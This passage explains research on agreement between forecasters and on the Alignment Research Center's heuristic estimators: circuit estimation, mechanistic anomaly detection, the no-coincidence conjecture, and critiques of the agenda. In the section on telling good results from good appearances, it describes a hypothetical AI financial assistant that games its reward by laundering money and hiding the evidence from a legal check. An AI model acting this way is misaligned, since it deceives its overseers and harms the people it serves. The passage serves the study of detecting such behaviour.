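In Chapter 8, Neyman, Raf Frongillo and Bo Waggoner rule this out with a condition called rectangle substitutes. Alice's signal must be worth no more to somebody who knows Bob's signal than it is to Charlie. This must hold however one narrows down the signals Alice and Bob might each have, because each message in a conversation narrows them. Under this condition, agreement implies accuracy. If the mean squared difference between their estimates at the end of any conversation is at most 4ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, then the mean squared distance between either estimate and the one they would reach by sharing everything is at most 10ε^(1/3).

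The proof divides Alice's possible estimates into N narrow bands. If Alice and Bob nearly agree, Bob can almost always tell from his own estimate which band hers is in, so learning the band would barely change his estimate. Charlie, who knows only the band, would gain little from Alice's full signal because her estimate varies so little within the band. By the substitutes condition, Alice's full signal would help Bob no more than it helps Charlie. Bob's estimate must therefore already be close to the fully informed one. Narrower bands reduce one part of the error (4/N²) but increase the other (2N√ε), and balancing the two gives the cube root.

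The theorem's bound is too weak for practical use. To guarantee a typical error of ten percentage points, Alice and Bob would have to agree to within about 0.006 points. Unless they typically agree to within 0.8 points, the bound guarantees no better accuracy than always saying 50%. Real conversations may go much better, since the theorem covers the worst case.

The condition is also demanding, but if it fails by a small amount (which the chapter defines precisely), the error bound rises by only that amount. Similar results hold for other measures of error, including one based on the log score.

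Prediction markets resemble these conversations. A trader who buys reveals that their estimate is above the current price, much as Alice does when she says "high", and a trader who disagrees with the price gives up a profit by not trading. The theorem therefore suggests that a price traders have settled on will be accurate if their information is substitutable. With XOR-like information, the price could stay at 50 cents even though the traders together know the answer. The analogy is imperfect because traders may hide what they know until they can make more money from it. Chen and Waggoner found that traders reveal everything at the first opportunity under a different strengthening of the basic substitutes condition. Neyman thinks the two results together suggest that some condition of this kind could lead traders to follow a protocol that ends in accurate prices, but he leaves open which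 condition and what sort of market this would require.

### Agreement without perfect reasoning

Aaronson's bound limits how much Alice and Bob must communicate, but not how much they must compute. To update on one of Bob's estimates, Alice must work out which signals could have led him to state it, given everything said so far. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces this inference with a much easier requirement. In its example, a doctor and a diagnostic model exchange predictions about one patient after another. Suppose the doctor predicts a 30% chance of disease and the model then predicts 40%. Among all patients for whom this happens in a given round, 40% should turn out to have the disease. The doctor's responses to the model must meet the same requirement.

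If both sides meet this requirement over enough patients, they come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds in all but a fraction δ of cases. This matches Aaronson's rate without requiring a shared prior or Bayesian calculation. The researchers also give an efficient way to turn any predictive model into one that meets the requirement. If the doctor and the model exchange only recommended treatments, the limit falls to 1/(εδ) rounds, where ε now measures how much worse each side thinks the other's recommendation is. A real doctor might not meet the requirement, but a hospital could check this from its records.

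These protocols make the final predictions more accurate than the initial ones, but they don't ensure that the two sides have pooled what they know. In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) give a protocol that does about as well as the best model in some class that can use both sides' data, although neither side ever sees the other's data. They assume that if any model in the class beats a constant guess, then some model using only one side's data also beats it, if only slightly. They describe this condition as a substantial generalization of the substitutes condition in Chapter 8. XOR fails it because the two bits together determine the answer, but each alone is useless.

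Another theorem shows, without any assumption about the prior, that when two perfect Bayesians reach agreement, the estimate they agree on is at least as accurate as the best linear function of everything they observed. The theorem applies to XOR, but it guarantees nothing better there than always predicting 50%, which is the best linear rule.

### Two people who both say almost zero

The LessWrong commenter who had worked with IARPA gave an example that poses a problem for both chapters. Alice and Bob are forecasting whether AI will cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Alice thinks AI will never be powerful enough to kill everyone, but that it would if it were. Bob thinks it will be powerful enough, but that anything so intelligent would be morally good. Both say almost 0%, but the commenter expected them to reach a much higher number if they talked.

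For example, suppose Alice gives the two steps probabilities of 1% and 99%, and Bob gives them 99% and 1%. Both report about 1% overall. Any kind of averaging of their reports still gives about 1%, and extremizing away from a higher prior pushes the answer lower. Exchanging final estimates doesn't help, because Alice and Bob already agree. But if they averaged their probabilities for each step, they would get 50% for each and 25% overall.

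Neyman agreed that no method can handle every information structure. He replied that Alice and Bob's information might be complementary here, and that his assumption is meant to exclude complementary information. He added that the assumption concerns the average over the whole structure, so one awkward case doesn't necessarily violate it.

But complementary information can't be the whole explanation. If Alice is a Bayesian with a correct prior, then the fully informed estimate must average 1% over all the occasions when she says 1%, so it can be 50% or more on at most one in fifty of them. Perfect Bayesians with a common prior would therefore rarely be in the commenter's situation. More likely, Alice and Bob started from different priors, or at least one of them is badly overconfident about one of the steps. The theorems of Chapters 7 and 8 cover neither possibility. A principal could still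 discover the problem by asking about each step separately, since the answers would then be 1% and 99%.

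## Heuristic estimation and the Alignment Research Center

A mathematician can be uncertain even with all the facts, unlike Alice and Bob, who each lack some of them. For example, the definition of a prime number determines how many primes lie below any limit, but nobody can count them when the limit is large enough. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) studied how people make good guesses in this situation and asked whether a computer program could follow the same rules.

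Neyman first interned at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2022, the year of that paper. Chapter 9 of his thesis continues the project and comes from work he did at ARC in spring 2023 with Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Václav Rozhoň and Mark Xu. He later joined ARC's staff.

### Guessing without a proof

The paper starts from a default rule. Somebody who has estimates of two quantities X and Y, but knows nothing about how they are related, should guess that

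E[XY] = E[X] E[Y].

For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities. The three researchers call this rule the presumption of independence. Anyone who notices a connection between X and Y can overturn it.

Twin primes show how such revisions work. Near e¹⁰⁰, a number with 44 digits, about 1% of whole numbers are prime. The default guess for how often k and k + 2 are both prime is therefore 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. But if k is prime then it is odd, so k + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to 0.02%. A prime k is also not a multiple of 3, so k + 2 is a multiple of 3 half the time instead of a third, which lowers the estimate to 0.015%. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and larger primes bring it to about 0.013%.

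The first correction was valid, but it left the estimate further from 0.013% than the default guess was. Christiano and colleagues accept that this will sometimes happen with any estimator, however good. A single observation can also overturn an estimate. The default guess for k and k + 1 is also 0.01%, but one of the two numbers is always even, so the right answer is zero.

Arguments of this kind are common in number theory. The researchers sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in the field and judged that they could find a convincing argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because nobody has a formal standard for which arguments count.

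A heuristic estimator would supply that standard. It is a hypothetical algorithm G that takes a quantity Y and a set of arguments π, and returns an estimate G(Y | π). It is modeled on a proof checker, a program that decides whether an alleged proof of a mathematical statement is valid. Both programs process the arguments they receive and don't have to find any themselves. But a proof checker can't settle a statement until it receives a valid proof or disproof, whereas a heuristic estimator always returns a best guess and revises it when more arguments arrive. The paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have, and its authors knew of no estimator with all six.

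### Estimating what a circuit does

Chapter 9 narrows the problem to Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates that turn a string of bits into a single 0 or 1. The task is to estimate the fraction of inputs for which a circuit outputs 1. Running the circuit on a random sample of 10,000 inputs usually gives this fraction to within one percentage point.

Sampling doesn't explain why a circuit gives the outputs it does. One of Neyman's circuits takes three positive integers a, b and c, and outputs 1 if the larger of a and b equals the larger of b and c. This happens whenever b is the largest of the three, which is about a third of the time, and also when a equals c, which is very rare if the integers can be large. Sampling gives an estimate of one third but treats (3, 9, 5) and (7, 2, 7) alike, since the circuit outputs 1 for both. An argument about b being the largest also gives one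 third, and it explains the first output but not the second. Neyman calls estimation from such arguments deductive circuit estimation.

He illustrates how a program could combine arguments using formulas made of three-variable clauses, such as (x₁ or x₂ or not x₃). The formula outputs 1 only if every clause is true. A random input makes a clause true with probability 7/8, so a formula with k clauses outputs 1 for (7/8)ᵏ of inputs on average over all the ways of placing the "nots". This average, A, is the starting estimate. For each variable, Neyman then calculates φᵢ, the average over only those formulas in which variable i has its "nots" in the same places as in the actual formula. The combined estimate is

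A + (φ₁ − A) + (φ₂ − A) + …

For the two-clause formula (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (x₁ or x₂ or x₄), the starting estimate is 49/64, or 76.6%. x₁ and x₂ each appear without a "not" in both clauses, which makes the clauses tend to be true together, so each variable adds 1/64. x₃ and x₄ appear only once each, so they don't change the estimate. The final estimate is 51/64, or 79.7%, and the true fraction is 52/64, or 81.3%. In a test on 10,000 random formulas with ten variables and five clauses, the method explained 78% of the variation in the true fractions.

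Neyman compares this to combining forecasts. In this comparison, each variable has an expert who knows only where that variable's "nots" are, A is the experts' shared prior, and φᵢ is expert i's forecast. Because the experts' evidence doesn't overlap, the formula adds up their shifts from the prior in full, which amounts to extremizing the average forecast by a factor equal to the number of experts. Neyman recommends the thesis's background material on forecasters with partial information as context for Chapter 9, but he doesn't derive the chapter from the forecasting results. Its question comes from the 2022 paper, and the formula above is ordinary linear regression.

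### Three properties that no fast estimator can combine

The regression formula can return a negative fraction, which is plainly wrong. Neyman therefore asks which properties an estimator can have at the same time, and concentrates on three:

- **Linearity.** The estimate for a circuit C equals the average of the estimates for the two circuits obtained by fixing one of its inputs at 0 or at 1: G(C | π) = ½ G(C[xᵢ = 0] | π) + ½ G(C[xᵢ = 1] | π).
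- **Respect for proofs.** A proof of a linear inequality, for example that one circuit outputs 1 no more often than another, can serve as an argument that forces the estimates to obey the same inequality, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- **0-1 boundedness.** Every estimate lies between 0 and 1.

Chapter 9 gives an algorithm that has the first two properties and runs in time polynomial in the length of its input. The algorithm collects all the inequalities that the arguments prove, and adds the equations that must hold between versions of the same circuit with different inputs fixed. It then uses a standard linear programming method to find numbers that satisfy all of these constraints. It uses these numbers to build a simple model of the circuit's output on each input, and averages the model's outputs to get the estimate. Given the appropriate proofs about the clause formulas,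 it returns exactly the regression estimate.

Neyman proves that if 0-1 boundedness is added as a third property, no polynomial-time estimator can have all three unless P = PP. P = PP would let computers quickly count the solutions of any clause formula, which computer scientists widely believe to be impossible.

The proof treats the positions of the "nots" as extra inputs, so one large circuit contains a family of formulas. The estimator receives a proof that this circuit outputs 1 for exactly (7/8)ᵏ of its inputs. It also receives eight short proofs per clause, each showing that the output is 0 whenever certain settings make that clause false. By linearity, the estimates for all the inputs covered by a short proof must average 0. None can be negative, so they are all 0.

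The short proofs cover every input for which the circuit outputs 0. For the remaining inputs the true output is 1, and boundedness caps the estimates at 1. Since all the estimates together must average (7/8)ᵏ, each of the remaining ones must be exactly 1. The estimator is therefore right about every input, and by linearity it gives the exact fraction of inputs that are solutions for any formula in the family. Multiplying that fraction by the number of possible inputs gives the number of solutions.

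Neyman is also dissatisfied that his algorithm picks arbitrarily among the many solutions the inequalities usually allow. Choosing the center of the solutions seems more principled, but it lets irrelevant arguments change the estimate. For example, if nothing is known about three circuits, the center puts each of them at 1/2. Suppose we then add a fourth circuit that outputs 1 only when the other three all do, along with the inequalities that hold for any four circuits related in this way. These inequalities reveal nothing about the first three circuits, but they raise the estimate for each to 14/25. The center shifts upward because the fourth fraction can vary more when the other three are fairly high. Neyman wants an estimator that ignores irrelevant arguments, but he has no formal definition of irrelevance.

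In a 2024 paper, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, he and four colleagues tried a different requirement, which is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors:

G(Y − G(Y | π) | π) = 0.

A forecaster who expects to raise their forecast tomorrow should raise it today, and an estimator should meet the same requirement. Because it is difficult to tell whether a given estimator does, the researchers also tried requiring its errors to average zero over a family of quantities. They ran into barriers in both problems on which they tested this idea.

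### Telling good results from good appearances

ARC wants such an estimator mainly for AI safety. Neyman gives the example of an AI financial assistant that earns a reward when it makes a profit and its actions pass a legal check. The assistant could earn the reward by trading well, or by laundering money and hiding the evidence. If it hides the evidence well enough, nobody can tell from its outputs which it did.

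ARC's proposal, called mechanistic anomaly detection, is to learn arguments while training the network. The arguments should explain why the assistant earns high rewards on a set of cases where it trades honestly. If the assistant then earns a high reward in a new case, but the estimator predicts a low one from the same arguments, the reward must have some other cause, so the system flags the case. With the three-integer circuit, an estimator given only the argument about b would flag (7, 2, 7).

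The method depends on the first set of cases being free of money laundering, since otherwise the arguments would explain the laundering too. It could also flag an honest strategy just because the strategy is new, and one ARC researcher has named such false alarms among the most serious objections to the plan.

### Whether explanations exist

The proposal also assumes that every important behavior of a network has an explanation. ARC bases this assumption on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. Neyman turned the principle into a precise conjecture in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

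The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which turn 3n bits into 3n bits so that different inputs always give different outputs. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs with that ending, and if the circuit behaved randomly, each would have a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing such an output. The chance that none of them does would therefore be about e^(−2ⁿ). For n = 10, one would expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the chance of seeing none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. But a circuit that flips every bit has this property for an obvious reason, since it turns the final n zeros into ones.

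Neyman conjectures that some polynomial-time checker can recognize all such reasons. The checker should accept at least one reasonably short explanation for each circuit with the property, and no explanation for 99% of random circuits. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a much stronger claim. He wrote that a disproof might cause ARC to lose faith that neural networks are explainable and to change direction. A proof would be less decisive for ARC's plans, because a short explanation can exist and still be very hard to find.

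### Competing with sampling

In *Competing with sampling* (November 2025), Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues set the more concrete goal of using explanations to estimate a network's average behavior more efficiently than sampling can.

Suppose a developer has a program that recognizes catastrophic outputs and wants to know how often an AI model would produce one. The program flags an output only if three conditions all hold. Each holds once in a million cases, and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent, so the chance of a catastrophic output is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three chances separately would take only about 3 million.

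This shortcut depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A safety estimate therefore can't rest on the presumption of independence alone, and the explanation has to capture any important connection between the conditions.

ARC's general conjecture is the matching sampling principle. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, states a version for random instances: for any architecture and any degree of precision, some "mechanistic" estimator does at least as well as sampling. For a trained network, the estimator would also need an explanation of what the network has learned. Winer concedes that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". The working rule is never to assume that unobserved behavior resembles observed behavior.

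The best evidence so far concerns multilayer perceptrons (a simple type of neural network) with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) developed a method from the 2022 paper. The method starts from a statistical description of all possible inputs and calculates how each layer changes that description, without running any input through the network. The simplest version tracks little more than averages. More accurate versions also track how pairs, and then larger groups, of neurons vary together.

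For a network of width n and fixed depth, sampling needs computing time of order n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. The new method needs only n/ε² if ε is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the researchers ran their main experiments with ReLU, a more common choice. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling.

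The method did especially well on rare events. For events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000, its typical error was under 30%, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, which would usually miss such an event.

But ARC needs to explain learned structure, and random weights contain none. When Wu and colleagues used their method to train a small network to imitate another, the method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the guarantees don't extend to partly trained networks. ARC also has methods that compete with sampling on other random problems, including random clause formulas like those in Chapter 9.

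Progress on trained networks is much more modest. In 2026, ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of small trained models that includes networks that pick out the second-largest number in a list. ARC's researchers had fully explained examples with 10 and 32 parameters, but left one with 432 parameters as an open challenge. The largest language models have more than a trillion parameters.

### Can the plan work?

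David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very skeptical of its plans. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he put the chance that the ambitious version of the agenda would succeed at about 0%, and reported that his colleagues usually said 10–20%.

Matolcsi worried most about facts that a network has absorbed from its data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and no analysis of the model's weights can explain the history behind that. An explanation therefore has to assume some such facts. But if it also assumes that the model behaves well when asked to, it is useless for detecting deception. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts an explanation may assume.

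He also did not see how to direct a limited search toward the explanations that matter. A model might encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. A search that rewarded deeper explanations could use up its effort rediscovering gravity and never find what makes the model behave well. He doubted the no-coincidence principle too, because ARC had found no simple argument for the Hadamard conjecture, a simple statement about matrices that mathematicians widely believe.

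In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi, a researcher who had returned to ARC said its position had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system, such as one chess program playing another, and takes facts for granted only when they come from outside data. It prefers the simplest such facts: the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is very simple, whereas the claim "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC also hopes to learn one explanation, about as large as the network, and to spend extra computing time on any details the explanation leaves out, instead of rationing its search among separate questions as it had planned.

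This answers the objection about where to draw the line, but it requires ARC to promise more, as the researcher acknowledged. Part of the search problem also remains, because ARC must still decide which facts about the outside data to model. Another ARC researcher had already conceded to Matolcsi that every realistic safety application must deal with the question of outside data.

Winer, who doesn't speak for all of ARC, described the plan as it stood in June 2026. Researchers would detect structure as a network acquires it during training, use that structure to improve an estimate of how often the network would cause a catastrophe, and train the network to lower that estimate. Mechanistic anomaly detection, the application Neyman proposed in Chapter 9, is now optional. ARC still needs estimators for a wide range of networks, tools for finding the structure, a way to handle real-world data,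 and a precise measure of good behavior.

By August 2026, Christiano had returned to ARC as its executive director. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) separates the plan into two bets: that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely, and that finding them for neural networks is feasible, which he gives less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Like Matolcsi, he therefore expects the full plan to fail, but he thinks that even a 10% chance justifies the work. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
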